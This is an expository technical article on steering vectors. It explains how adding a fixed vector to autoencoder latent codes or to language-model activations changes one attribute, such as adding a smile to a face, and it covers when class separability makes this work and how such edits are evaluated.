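# Steering vectors in autoencoder latent spaces: changing one attribute by adding a fixed vector

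## Autoencoders, latent codes and the edit that adds a vector

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that changes one attribute of a neural network's output when added to the network's internal representation of an input. The simplest setting is an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which the first compresses an image into a short list of numbers and the second turns that list back into an image. Adding a suitable vector to the list for a photograph of a solemn face makes the second network produce nearly the same face, but smiling. Researchers have used this method since 2015 to add smiles, glasses and fringes to faces, and it has spread to language models.

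Oddly, the same vector works for every photograph. It contains no information about the person, the lighting or the angle of the head, so something else must fit the new smile to the original face.

### Encoder, decoder and reconstruction

A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel. Call that list $x$. The encoder $f$ maps $x$ to a much shorter list $z = f(x)$, the latent code, and the decoder $g$ maps the code back to an image $\hat{x} = g(z)$, the reconstruction. Training adjusts the internal weights of both networks together until the reconstructions resemble the inputs. The usual measure of resemblance, which Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, gives in this form, is the squared difference between the two images, averaged over the training set:

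$$\min_{f,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\|x - g(f(x))\|^2$$

This quantity is the reconstruction loss. *An Introduction to Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (2025) describes the autoencoder as having, in effect, to act as the identity function while passing every input through a bottleneck. If the code were as long as the image, the autoencoder could simply copy the input. A short code has no room for a full copy, so the encoder has to keep whatever helps most in reconstructing the training images, and the decoder's weights can store the regularities that all faces share. The loss has no term for smiles, so if a smile corresponds to a direction among the codes, that direction is a by-product of training the autoencoder to compress images.

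Training with squared error makes reconstructions blurry wherever the code doesn't determine a detail, such as the exact path of a strand of hair. The guess with the lowest expected error is the average of all the possibilities, and averaging many sharp images produces a blurred one.

Many of the face experiments use a variational autoencoder, or VAE, the version that Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. A plain encoder produces one code per image. A VAE's encoder produces a small cloud of codes, which it describes by a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each number, and during training the decoder receives a random draw $z = \mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The loss also gains a second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far each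 cloud lies from a standard Gaussian:

$$\sum_k \left[\frac{\sigma_k^2 - 1 + \mu_k^2}{2} - \ln \sigma_k\right]$$

The KL term is zero only when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1, so it pulls the clouds toward one another and toward the origin, while the reconstruction loss pushes them apart so that the decoder can distinguish the images. Without the KL term, the codes can be scattered with gaps between them, and a code from a gap often decodes to nonsense, as Shirvani notes. This matters for editing because adding a vector to a code gives a new code that no photograph produced. According to *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017), a VAE with the noise reduced to zero and the KL term removed is a classical autoencoder.

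### The offset edit

Let $v$ be a steering vector, a list of the same length as the code, and let $\alpha$ be a number, the strength. The offset edit encodes the image, adds $\alpha v$ to the code entry by entry, and decodes the sum:

$$x_\alpha = g(f(x) + \alpha v)$$

Suppose the photograph shows a woman with closed lips in front of a grey wall, and $v$ is a smile vector. The encoder turns the photograph into a code $z$, which records her face shape, her hair, the light, the wall and her lack of a smile, all mixed together across its entries. Usually no single entry represents the smile, and adding $v$ changes many entries a little. The decoder then draws the face described by the new code, $z + v$.

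At $\alpha = 0$ the code is unchanged, and the output is the plain reconstruction. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, treats reconstruction as an edit that adds zero to the code. The reconstruction already differs from the original photograph because the autoencoder has lost some skin texture and stray hairs. The reconstruction, not the photograph, is therefore the right baseline for judging an edited image.

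At $\alpha = 1$ she should smile in an ordinary way. If the vector is the average code of smiling faces minus the average code of non-smiling faces, adding it moves the average non-smiling code exactly onto the average smiling code, and moves her own code by the same amount. Values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 should give a half-formed smile. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) showed a smooth transition of this kind for a non-smiling man. *Improving Variational Autoencoder with Deep Feature Consistent and Generative Adversarial Training* (2019) contains similar series that run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with vectors computed from 2,000 smiling and 2,000 non-smiling faces.

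At $\alpha = 2$ the code moves twice as far in the same direction, and the smile should become broader than the typical smile in the data. It may also start to look wrong. White warns that latent spaces contain "dead zones", regions that the codes of real images never occupy, and the decoder isn't trained on codes from those regions. How far the code can move before the smile looks wrong varies with the model and the face.

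A strength of $-1$ moves her code away from those of the smiling faces. She isn't smiling, so her mouth should become more downturned or sadder. On a face that already smiles, the same setting should remove the smile. In *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder*, subtracting the vector from a smiling woman's code removed her smile by changing only the shape of her mouth. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, reproduce a series by White in which one face changes from smiling to sad along a single smile vector.

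These interpretations of $\alpha$ depend on the length of $v$. Doubling $v$ and halving $\alpha$ gives the same edit, so a strength of 1 in one study may not match a strength of 1 in another. When $v$ has length one, for example, $\alpha$ measures the distance moved in the latent space.

### One vector, a different smile on each face

The edit adds the same vector to every code, but the change in pixels must differ between images because mouths differ in position, width and colour. The decoder's nonlinearity turns the constant change in the code into a suitable change in each image. The easiest way to see this is to consider a linear decoder.

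A linear decoder has the form $g(z) = Wz + b$, with a fixed table of weights $W$ and a fixed image $b$. The edit then changes the image by

$$g(z + \alpha v) - g(z) = \alpha W v$$

The code $z$ has dropped out, so every photograph receives the same overlay, a faint average smile at the average position of a mouth. *Generative Models* (2026) points out that an autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder, trained on squared error, is equivalent to principal component analysis, the classical method of describing data by the directions in which they vary most. Offset edits in the codes of such an autoencoder therefore add the same overlay to every image.

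For a nonlinear decoder, a small step changes the image by approximately $\alpha J(z) v$, where $J(z)$ is the table of rates at which each pixel changes with each entry of the code. Because $J(z)$ depends on $z$, the same vector can change different images by different amounts. For example, suppose a code has two entries, skin brightness $b$ and smile $s$, and the decoder computes the brightness of one pixel in the crease beside the mouth as $b(1 - 0.5s)$. Adding the vector $(0, 1)$ raises $s$ by one. If $s$ starts at 0, the pixel falls from 0.8 to 0.4 on a face with $b = 0.8$, and from 0.4 to 0.2 on a face with $b = 0.4$. Both creases darken by half, which looks right on both faces, although the second pixel changes by only half as much as the first. A real decoder makes similar adjustments across thousands of pixels and many code entries, and they affect position and shape as well as brightness.

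In *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015), Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues added a vector for bangs to the latent codes of face images, and the new bangs matched the colour and texture of each person's hair. They judged the match by eye from example images, but pasting the same pixels onto every face could not have produced it.

Because the decoder is nonlinear, adding the same $v$ to different codes can produce a smile suited to each face, but it may not. The same $v$ could add a smile in one region of the latent space and change the hairstyle in another, depending on how training has arranged the codes.

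### CelebA, and where the vector comes from

Finding a smile vector normally requires faces labelled as smiling or not smiling. Most of the face experiments take them from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that accompanied *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). According to *K-FACE* (2021), it contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people. A professional labelling company marked each image yes or no on 40 attributes, such as smiling, eyeglasses, bangs, blond hair and wearing a hat.

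The smiling label applies to 48 per cent of the collection's images in White's tabulation, so neither class is short of examples. Most experiments use a version with the faces aligned by their landmarks, so eyes and mouths fall in about the same place. Larsen and colleagues found that their plain VAE drew the front of the face sharply but blurred toward the edges, where nothing lines up. The labels are human judgements and reflect the labellers' habits. White subtracted a vector built from the "blurry" label to sharpen images and found that this also brightened them, apparently because the labellers had been more likely to call dark pictures blurry.

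The autoencoder itself usually trains on the images alone, and the labels come in afterwards, when someone looks for $v$. There are four main ways to get it:

- Averaging subtracts the mean code of the faces without the attribute from the mean code of the faces with it, which gives the mean-difference vector.
- Fitting a boundary means training a linear classifier to separate the two sets of codes and taking the boundary normal, the direction perpendicular to the dividing plane.
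- Optimising against a fixed decoder starts from an arbitrary vector and adjusts it, with the autoencoder's weights frozen, until the decoded images show the attribute.
- Training with the autoencoder treats $v$ as one more set of weights, so that encoder, decoder and vector adapt to each other from the start.

### From word analogies to faces, and on to language models

The idea began with programs that learn to predict words from their neighbours. These programs assign each word a vector, and differences between the vectors turned out to carry meaning. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) describe the best-known case in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*: the vector for "King", minus the one for "Man", plus the one for "Woman", is closest to the vector for "Queen". The offset from "Man" to "King" therefore also leads from "Woman" to "Queen", which makes this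 an offset edit applied to words instead of faces.

The arithmetic was less exact than the example suggests. The search for the nearest word excluded the words in the question, so "King" and "Woman" could not be answers. On a test of nearly 20,000 analogies, where only the exact expected word counted, one of the paper's two new models scored 55 per cent on questions about meaning and 59 per cent on those about grammar, far above chance for a vocabulary of many thousands of words.

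In 2015, *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* applied the same arithmetic to faces. It used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains an image generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real photographs. Using one example per concept gave unstable results, but averaging the codes of three examples made them consistent. This kind of GAN has no encoder, so it could not edit a photograph of a real person. Larsen and colleagues added an encoder by combining a GAN with a VAE. They encoded the CelebA images, took differences between mean codes to get what they called visual attribute vectors, and cited the word analogies as their inspiration. The next year, White adopted the method under the name "smile vector" and ran an online service that added smiles to pictures or removed them.

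The term "steering vector" came later, from work on language models. In *Harnessing the Latent Space*, Subramani (2026) traces it to a 2022 paper he wrote with two colleagues, where it meant only a vector that makes a frozen language model produce one particular sentence word for word. They also averaged such vectors over positive and over negative reviews and used the difference to change the sentiment of a sentence. The result again depended on the strength. "The desserts were very bland" did not change at 0.5 or 1, but at 1.5 the desserts became "very tasty". Pushing a favourable sentence hard in the opposite direction produced the repetitive "taste is bitter taste is bitter", much as too high an $\alpha$ distorts a face.

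Language-model researchers now use "steering vector" for any vector that pushes the output toward a concept, and they mostly add it to activations, the numbers that a network's layers compute as they process an input. The operation is still the addition of $\alpha v$, but the network's remaining layers, rather than a separate decoder, turn the shifted activations into text. *AxBench* (2025), a comparison of steering methods, traces the averaging technique back to Larsen and colleagues, though it wrongly places their vectors in the GAN's discriminator instead of among the encoder's codes.

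## Why one vector can work, and when the two classes must be separable

One vector can add a smile to every face if training has placed the smiling codes at a constant offset from the non-smiling ones. In the ideal case, each code splits into two parts:

$$z = s\,u + r$$

Here $u$ is a fixed direction in the latent space, and $s$ is $+1$ for a smiling face and $-1$ for a non-smiling one. The remainder $r$ holds everything else, such as the shape of the face, the hair and the wall behind it. It must also be independent of $s$, so that smiling and non-smiling faces have the same mix of face shapes, hairstyles and walls.

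Now take $v = 2u$. Adding it to a non-smiling code gives

$$(-u + r) + 2u = u + r,$$

which is the code of a smiling face with the same remainder. The woman in front of the grey wall keeps her hair and her wall because $r$ hasn't changed. The new code should also decode well. Since $r$ varies in the same way in both classes, the shifted codes land exactly where the codes of real smiling faces lie, and the decoder's training covered that region.

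Even outside the ideal case, adding the same vector to every code preserves the differences between codes, so the edit can't move two people with different codes onto the same one. But the attribute can easily fail to be independent of the rest of the code. If the smiling faces in a collection wear lipstick more often than the others, the rest of the code also differs on average between the two classes, and a vector computed from the class averages will add some lipstick along with the smile.

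Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, start from a paired version of the ideal case. Their data are pairs of language-model activations: $h_+$ comes from an answer that shows some behaviour, and $h_-$ from an answer to the same question that doesn't. If $h_+ = h_- + v^*$ for every pair, the average difference is exactly $v^*$. Real pairs don't agree so neatly. Im and Li prove that the average difference is still the best single vector, in the sense that it minimises the expected squared distance between $h_- + v$ and $h_+$. To see why, write $D$ for the difference $h_+ - h_-$ and $\bar D$ for its average. Then

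$$\mathbb{E}\|D - v\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|D - \bar D\|^2 + \|\bar D - v\|^2.$$

Only the last term depends on $v$, and it is zero at $v = \bar D$. The error that remains is the other term, which measures how much the differences vary from pair to pair. Face collections rarely contain the same photograph with and without a smile, but $\bar D$ can be computed without pairs, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

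The theorem is about distances between activations, which may not reflect what a model writes, so Im and Li also tested the vectors on a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta's Llama family, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. The mean difference gave the highest accuracy on all seven. On questions about refusing requests, it reached 90 per cent, compared with 80 for a vector from a linear classifier and 64 and 66 for two vectors from principal component analysis. Principal component analysis picks the direction of greatest variation, which was sometimes almost perpendicular to the direction that distinguished the two kinds of answer.

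### Overlap, stripes and flat boundaries

If an autoencoder reproduces both smiling and non-smiling faces correctly, the codes for the two classes cannot overlap. The decoder is a function, so it always produces the same image from the same code. If a smiling and a non-smiling photograph had the same code, both would be decoded with the same mouth.

Requiring that the two classes share no codes is a weak condition, since they could still interlock like the teeth of two combs. Linear separability is stronger because it requires a direction $w$ and a threshold $t$ such that $w \cdot z > t$ for every smiling code and $w \cdot z < t$ for every non-smiling one.

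An offset edit at one fixed strength can work even when the two classes are not linearly separable. Suppose the code is a single number between 0 and 10, with codes spread evenly over that range. Faces with codes from 0 to 1 don't smile, faces from 1 to 2 do, faces from 2 to 3 don't, and so on in ten alternating stripes. Adding $v = 1$ moves every non-smiling code into the smiling stripe above it, so the edit works on every non-smiling face. The mean-difference vector is also 1, so averaging would find it. Yet no single threshold separates the classes, and the best one classifies only 60 per cent of the codes correctly.

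Varying $\alpha$ reveals the problem with the stripes. At $\alpha = 2$, almost every face is solemn again. At $\alpha = 0.5$, half of the faces have switched to smiling, although one would expect a half-formed smile on every face. Subtracting the vector makes most solemn faces smile, just as adding it does.

With a flat boundary, the effect of $\alpha$ is predictable. The position of an edited code relative to the boundary depends on

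$$w \cdot (z + \alpha v) = w \cdot z + \alpha\,(w \cdot v),$$

which is a straight line in $\alpha$. If $w \cdot v$ is positive, this score only rises as the strength increases. The code crosses the boundary once, at $\alpha = (t - w \cdot z)/(w \cdot v)$, and never returns. A smile that grows steadily with $\alpha$, and disappears when $\alpha$ is negative, relies on this one-way behaviour.

A curved boundary also works, as long as every line in the direction of $v$ crosses it only once. The $\alpha$ needed could then depend on the rest of the picture, so two equally solemn faces might start to smile at different values because their hair or lighting differs.

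For some layouts of the codes, no single vector works at any strength. Suppose the first entry of a two-entry code is $-1$ for a head turned left and $+1$ for a head turned right. Smiling faces have codes near $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and non-smiling faces near $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. This is the layout of XOR (exclusive or), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Making a face smile without turning the head requires adding $(0, 2)$ if the head is turned right and $(0, -2)$ if it is turned left. The classes don't overlap, but if the four groups are equally large, both classes average to the origin, so the mean-difference vector is zero.

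Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, argue that language model activations often form clusters, so a single mean difference fits them poorly. They divide each class into clusters, match the clusters of one class to those of the other, and move each activation by a weighted blend of the cluster-to-cluster shifts, so that activations near a cluster mostly receive that cluster's shift. This method can push two groups in opposite directions, but because the displacement depends on the input, it is not a steering vector in the sense used here.

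### Many vectors cross the same boundary

Linear separability guarantees that adding some vector will move a code across the flat boundary between the classes, but it doesn't limit what else that vector changes. Crossing requires only that $w \cdot v$ is positive. Suppose the first entry of a code records the smile and the second records glasses. Adding $(2, 0)$ or $(2, 3)$ produces a smile, but $(2, 3)$ also adds glasses.

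A natural way to limit the other changes is to cross by the shortest route, which runs along the boundary normal. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, prove that the mean-difference vector points along this route if the codes meet two conditions:

- The codes of both classes together form one elliptical cloud. The density at a point depends only on its distance from the centre, measured relative to the cloud's width in each direction.
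- A flat boundary divides the classes without error, and it is perpendicular to one of the cloud's principal axes, the perpendicular directions along which an ellipse or ellipsoid is symmetric.

By this symmetry, the density stays the same if we flip the sign of every code's coordinate along any principal axis other than the one that separates the classes. The class also stays the same, because it depends only on the separating axis. Within each class, every code therefore has an equally likely mirror image, so the flipped coordinate averages to zero. Since this holds for every other principal axis, both class means lie on the separating axis, and their difference points along it. That axis is also the shortest way from one class to the other, because a path at an angle $\theta$ to it is longer by a factor of $1/\cos\theta$.

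Even a small tilt of the boundary breaks the result, though Bodin and colleagues call the condition on the axis mild because the separating axis may be a long or a short one. For an elliptical cloud with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the codes spread in every direction, the mean difference points along $\Sigma w$ rather than along the boundary normal $w$. Take a cloud in two dimensions with a spread of 2 along one axis and 1 along the other, and a boundary at 45 degrees to both. The mean difference then points 31 degrees away from the normal. Adding it moves a code 0.6 units sideways for every unit toward the boundary, and the sideways movement may change other attributes.

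In the theorem, a boundary cuts one elliptical cloud in two, so unlike in the ideal case, the two classes aren't shifted copies of the same shape. The mean difference gives the shortest direction across the boundary, but adding it won't move one class exactly onto the other.

### How much spread a fixed vector can tolerate

So far $s$ has been exactly $-1$ or $+1$. Real expressions vary, so the codes of each class spread out along the smile axis. We model their positions on this axis as Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, with mean $-1$ for non-smiling faces and $+1$ for smiling faces. The boundary between the classes lies at 0, and the steering vector has length 2 along the axis.

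A non-smiling code changes sides if it starts below 0 and ends above it. It must therefore start between $-2$ and 0, and the share of codes that do so is

$$\Phi(1/\sigma) - \Phi(-1/\sigma) = 2\,\Phi(1/\sigma) - 1,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below $x$. The separation index $d'$, the distance between the class means divided by the typical spread within a class, is $2/\sigma$ in this example.

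| Spread $\sigma$ | Separation index $d'$ | Cross from below 0 to above 0 | Start above 0 | End below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 99.9% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 68% | 16% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The codes that start above 0 are already on the smiling side, although their faces are labeled "not smiling". The codes that end below 0 started below −2, so a shift of 2 doesn't bring them to the boundary.

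A larger strength helps only the codes that fell short. With $\sigma = 1$, 68 per cent of codes cross at $\alpha = 1$ and 84 per cent at $\alpha = 2$. But at $\alpha = 2$ the average edited code lies at $+3$, well beyond the smiling mean. Half of the edited codes are above $+3$, where only about 2 per cent of real smiling codes lie, so the decoder has had little training there.

In every row of the table, the shift carries the non-smiling class exactly onto the smiling class, because the two spreads are equal. Yet at $\sigma = 1.5$, half of the individual faces don't cross the boundary, so matching the classes as wholes is not enough to change every face. Discussing their theorem, Im and Li similarly note that the vector with the lowest average error can still fail on individual examples, and that poor separation in the data limits any vector.

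The stripes have a separation index $d'$ of only about 0.35, but a shift of 1 works on every code. A low $d'$ is therefore a warning when each class forms a single cluster, but it doesn't prove that no vector can work.

### When one class spreads wider than the other

A shift moves the centre of a class but does not change its shape. If non-smiling codes have a spread of 1.5 and smiling codes a spread of 0.5, the shifted codes have the right mean but three times the right spread. A code at $-2.5$, one standard deviation below the non-smiling mean, moves to $-0.5$, which is still below 0 and three standard deviations below the smiling mean.

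Rescaling solves this. Measure how far the code lies from its own class mean, multiply that distance by the ratio of the spreads, and add the result to the other class's mean:

$$T(z) = \mu_+ + \frac{\sigma_+}{\sigma_-}(z - \mu_-)$$

The code at $-2.5$ now moves to $1 + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1.5) = 0.5$, which is above 0. It is one standard deviation below the smiling mean, the same relative position it had among the non-smiling faces.

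In a latent space with many entries, the covariance matrices $\Sigma_-$ and $\Sigma_+$ take the place of the two spreads. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, derive the map that gives one class the mean and covariance of the other while changing the codes as little as possible in squared distance:

$$T(z) = \mu_+ + W(z - \mu_-), \qquad W = \Sigma_-^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_-^{1/2}\,\Sigma_+\,\Sigma_-^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_-^{-1/2}$$

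If the two covariances are equal, $W$ is the identity and the map only adds the mean-difference vector. Singh and colleagues also prove that when only the means have to match, adding this vector is the smallest change any affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) can make. Abdullaev and colleagues express the equal-covariance condition through optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. Between two Gaussians, the optimal map is a pure shift only when the covariances are equal.

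Singh and colleagues compared the two maps on short biographies from the web, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. They moved the representations of men's biographies toward those of women's, trained a classifier to predict the profession, and measured the gap between the genders in how well it recognised each profession. With representations from BERT, a language encoder, the average gap was 0.155 before any change. Matching the means reduced it to 0.141, and matching the covariances as well reduced it to 0.093. Matching the covariances also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79.7 to 78.5 per cent.

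In a test on the language model GPT-2, the share of toxic completions fell from 25 per cent to 16 with the shift and to 9 with the full map, though the text became less fluent. The two maps did equally well on a third task, involving dialect in tweets, so differences in covariance evidently matter for only some attributes.

The full map has a drawback for editing faces, because the matrix $W$ reshapes the class in every direction, including those unrelated to smiling. If the smiling faces in a collection vary less in hair colour than the non-smiling ones, $W$ will pull the edited faces toward the average hair colour, even though the edit should leave hair alone. *MidSteer* (2026) draws a similar contrast between Singh and colleagues' method and its own affine edit, which minimises changes outside the part of the space that carries the concept and doesn't try to match whole distributions.

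### Separation and steering in language models

Researchers can test the link between separation and steering broadly in language models, because they can compute vectors for dozens of behaviours in the same model and see which ones work. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) did this for 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. One question tests for a preference for immediate rewards by offering 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week.

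For each behaviour, Braun ran Llama 2-7B-Chat on 250 questions with each of the two answers filled in, recorded the activations at layer 13 of 32, and computed the mean-difference vector. Braun then added the vector at strength 1 on 500 new questions and measured how far the model's preference moved toward the intended answer.

To measure separation, Braun projected the activations onto the line through the two class means and scaled it so that the means lay at $-1$ and $+1$, as in the example above. The separation index was

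$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each projected class. Behaviours with a higher $d'$ showed larger average effects and fewer failures. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, the two classes formed distinct clusters along the line, and for the hardest they overlapped heavily.

On about a third of all test questions, the vector moved the model away from the intended answer, and for individual behaviours the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent. This can't happen in the worked example, because adding $v$ always moves a code toward the smiling side, even if it doesn't get there. The cause may be a layout closer to XOR. Braun found that for the behaviours that were hardest to steer, the differences between paired activations pointed in scattered directions, some perpendicular to the average.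 Changing the style of prompt didn't help much. Braun computed vectors from seven styles, and they pointed in quite different directions, but the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer with all of them.

Part of the correlation may simply reflect the lengths of the vectors. Scattered differences cancel when averaged, which makes the mean-difference vector shorter, and Braun added each vector without rescaling it. The poorly separated behaviours therefore also received weaker steering. That could explain some of the smaller effects, but not why so many answers moved the wrong way.

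Braun also used linear discriminant analysis, which accounts for the spread within each class, to look for directions that separate the classes better. Along the direction it found, the classes didn't overlap, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. This doesn't show much about the model, because the analysis used only 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can divide 1,000 points under almost any labelling. A convincing test of linear separability needs codes that weren't used to fit the boundary.

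In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the comparison to six models and 38 datasets. They divided the squared distance between the class means by the total variance of the two classes in all directions, not only along the vector. They measured steerability by how quickly the model's preference for the intended answer rose with $\alpha$. The correlation between this ratio and steerability was 0.76, and 0.74 when they controlled for either the dataset or the layer.

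To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the attribute's true direction. Separation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the mean-difference vector matched that direction. Good separation may therefore predict good steering partly because it indicates that the mean-difference vector is close to the true direction.

Both studies are correlational. Braun suggests that separation and reliable steering could have a common cause, which is that the model represents only some behaviours along a clean straight direction. A stronger test would deliberately change the separation, for instance by training a network to keep the classes apart, and check whether steering improves. One of the later cases trains a network this way for smiles.

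Ordinary training also changes the separation. In *Linear Steerability in Language Models*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked this change across saved versions of two 7-billion-parameter models. In one of them, a vector for anger had no notable effect until about 68 per cent of the way through training, then its effect rose sharply. Anger and fear became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, which also responded more weakly. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, vectors meant to favour correct answers lowered accuracy early in training and raised it later.

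She and colleagues attribute the change to growing linear separability. Their evidence is indirect, since they measured how strongly activations aligned with the vector and did not test a classifier on new examples. They also used ChatGPT to rate the emotion in the outputs and chose the steering strength by trial and error.

The most relevant result for autoencoders is that the model could write angry text when prompted well before adding a vector could make it do so. A network can evidently represent an attribute well enough to use it before that attribute lies along a single direction. Similarly, an autoencoder may reconstruct smiles accurately, with no overlap between smiling and non-smiling faces in its latent space, even though no single vector moves faces from one class to the other.

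## How to check that an edit changed only its target

Well-separated classes make a clean edit more likely, but confirming one requires checking the decoded images. For a smile edit, this means measuring whether the face now smiles, is still the same person, and has the same background, and whether other attributes, such as age or glasses, changed. Separate networks can score each of these on thousands of faces, but every network misses some kinds of errors, so a bad edit can still score well.

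### The reconstruction baseline

Each check uses the photograph $x$, the unedited reconstruction $x_0 = g(f(x))$ and the edited image $x_\alpha$. Comparing $x_\alpha$ with $x_0$ separates the effect of the vector from errors introduced by the autoencoder. For example, if a face-recognition network gives the photograph a similarity of 0.72 to the reconstruction and 0.70 to the edited image, the vector caused little of the apparent loss of identity.

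Comparing the edited image with the original photograph is still necessary, because anyone who uses the edit gets the total change, including any damage from the autoencoder. If the autoencoder has already erased an earring, comparing the edited image with the reconstruction won't reveal the loss.

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, turn the baseline into a measure called composition, the distance between a photograph and the result of applying a null edit $m$ times. For an autoencoder, the null edit is plain reconstruction, and repeating it makes faults such as blur easier to see. Their second measure, reversibility, tests whether an edit can be undone. For a smile vector, this means adding the smile, decoding, encoding the new image, subtracting the vector and decoding again:

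$$x' = g(f(x) + v), \qquad x'' = g(f(x') - v), \qquad \text{reversibility} = d(x, x'')$$

Here $d$ is any distance between images. Without the second encoding, the test would be trivial, because $z + v - v$ is always $z$.

*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returns the original photograph scores perfectly on both measures. Such a model would also score perfectly on any other measure of what an edit preserves, so these measures are of little use without a measure of whether the target attribute changed.

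### Whether the face now smiles

The usual measure is the flip rate. Take the faces whose reconstructions a smile classifier $c$ labels "not smiling", and count how many it labels "smiling" after the edit:

$$F(\alpha) = \frac{\#\{i : c(g(z_i)) = 0 \ \text{and}\ c(g(z_i + \alpha v)) = 1\}}{\#\{i : c(g(z_i)) = 0\}}$$

The classifier should take images as input and should not have been used to find $v$. A vector optimised against a classifier may raise that classifier's smile score because of quirks in the classifier, without producing a convincing smile.

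Using an independent classifier doesn't help if it shares a bias with the vector because both were derived from the same labels. In CelebA, White found that 58 per cent of the people without the "male" label smile, compared with 42 per cent of those with it. A classifier trained on these labels can therefore give feminine faces higher smile scores. A mean-difference vector from the same labels makes faces more feminine as well as adding a smile, so the classifier may count this side effect as part of the smile instead of revealing it.

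Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, measured such biases by turning the method around. They used vectors for other CelebA attributes to edit generated faces and recorded the average change in a smile classifier's score:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_z\left[c(g(z + d)) - c(g(z))\right]$$

Here $c$ is a score between 0 and 1, and $d$ is a vector for an attribute that should not affect the score, such as youth or a beard. Several of these attributes did affect the smile score. The test relies on each edit changing only its target attribute. Denton and colleagues balanced the smiling and "male" labels before computing their vectors. Monteiro and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for the classifier, resampling its training data until the attributes are independent.

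The classifier may also be inaccurate. In *FED-Bench*, a benchmark for editing facial expressions, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three specialised recognisers on seven expressions in film stills, and none reached 40 per cent accuracy. Telling whether someone is smiling is easier, but a paper that reports a flip rate should still report the classifier's error rate on real photographs.

### Identity and background

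Face-recognition networks turn a face into a list of numbers, an embedding, and their training makes the embeddings of one person's photographs point in similar directions. If $e$ is such a network, the identity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\text{ID} = \frac{e(x_0) \cdot e(x_\alpha)}{\|e(x_0)\|\,\|e(x_\alpha)\|}$$

Xue and colleagues and *CASL* (2026) both compute it with ArcFace, a widely used recognition network, between the original and edited images.

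Real photographs can provide a scale for the similarity score. *MYSTIQUE* (2026), a study of transferring one person's face onto another image, compares each result with 24 held-out photographs of the person and reports how a real photograph scores on the same comparison. Some generated faces scored higher than the real photograph, so a high score doesn't prove a perfect likeness. The recognition network that computes the score must also stay out of training. *LAFR* (2025), which restores damaged face images, uses ArcFace only for evaluation because training with an ArcFace loss would directly improve the ArcFace score.

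Recognition networks learn to ignore features that vary between photographs of the same person, such as hairstyle, make-up and lighting. An edit that changes the hairstyle may therefore barely lower the similarity score. Xue and colleagues asked people which of two edited images better preserved a person's identity. Scores from ArcFace, a recognition network, matched the majority's choice on 66 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This was the best result among the six measures they tried.

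For the background, a segmentation network marks the face, and the check covers only the set $M$ of pixels outside it. Xue and colleagues use the root-mean-square difference, which with the reconstruction as baseline is

$$\text{BG} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M}\left(x_0(p) - x_\alpha(p)\right)^2}$$

*Mind the RefGAP* (2026) uses LPIPS to measure changes outside the face mask. LPIPS compares the activations that two images produce in an image-recognition network, so a tiny shift in a textured wall affects it less than it affects pixel error. The mask should come from the unedited image, because a mask drawn on the edited one could expand to include unintended changes and leave them out of the measurement. Adding a margin around the face keeps cheeks widened by a smile from being counted as unintended changes.

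*FED-Bench* shows that a single score can mislead. With short instructions, the editor with the highest identity score, 0.86, changed the face only about a third as much as it should have. Another editor had one of the smallest background errors but an identity score of 0.11, because it had replaced the person. To detect edits that change the face too little, Xue and colleagues divide the LPIPS change in the face by the change in a reference image of the same person with the intended expression. Most face collections, including CelebA, lack such reference images.

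### Other attributes, at matched strength

Attribute dependency measures how much the other attributes change when the target changes by a given amount. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) introduced it for faces from StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN. The measure uses one classifier per attribute and tracks changes in logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. Probabilities level off near 0 and 1, so light and heavy lipstick can both score 0.99 while their logits still differ.

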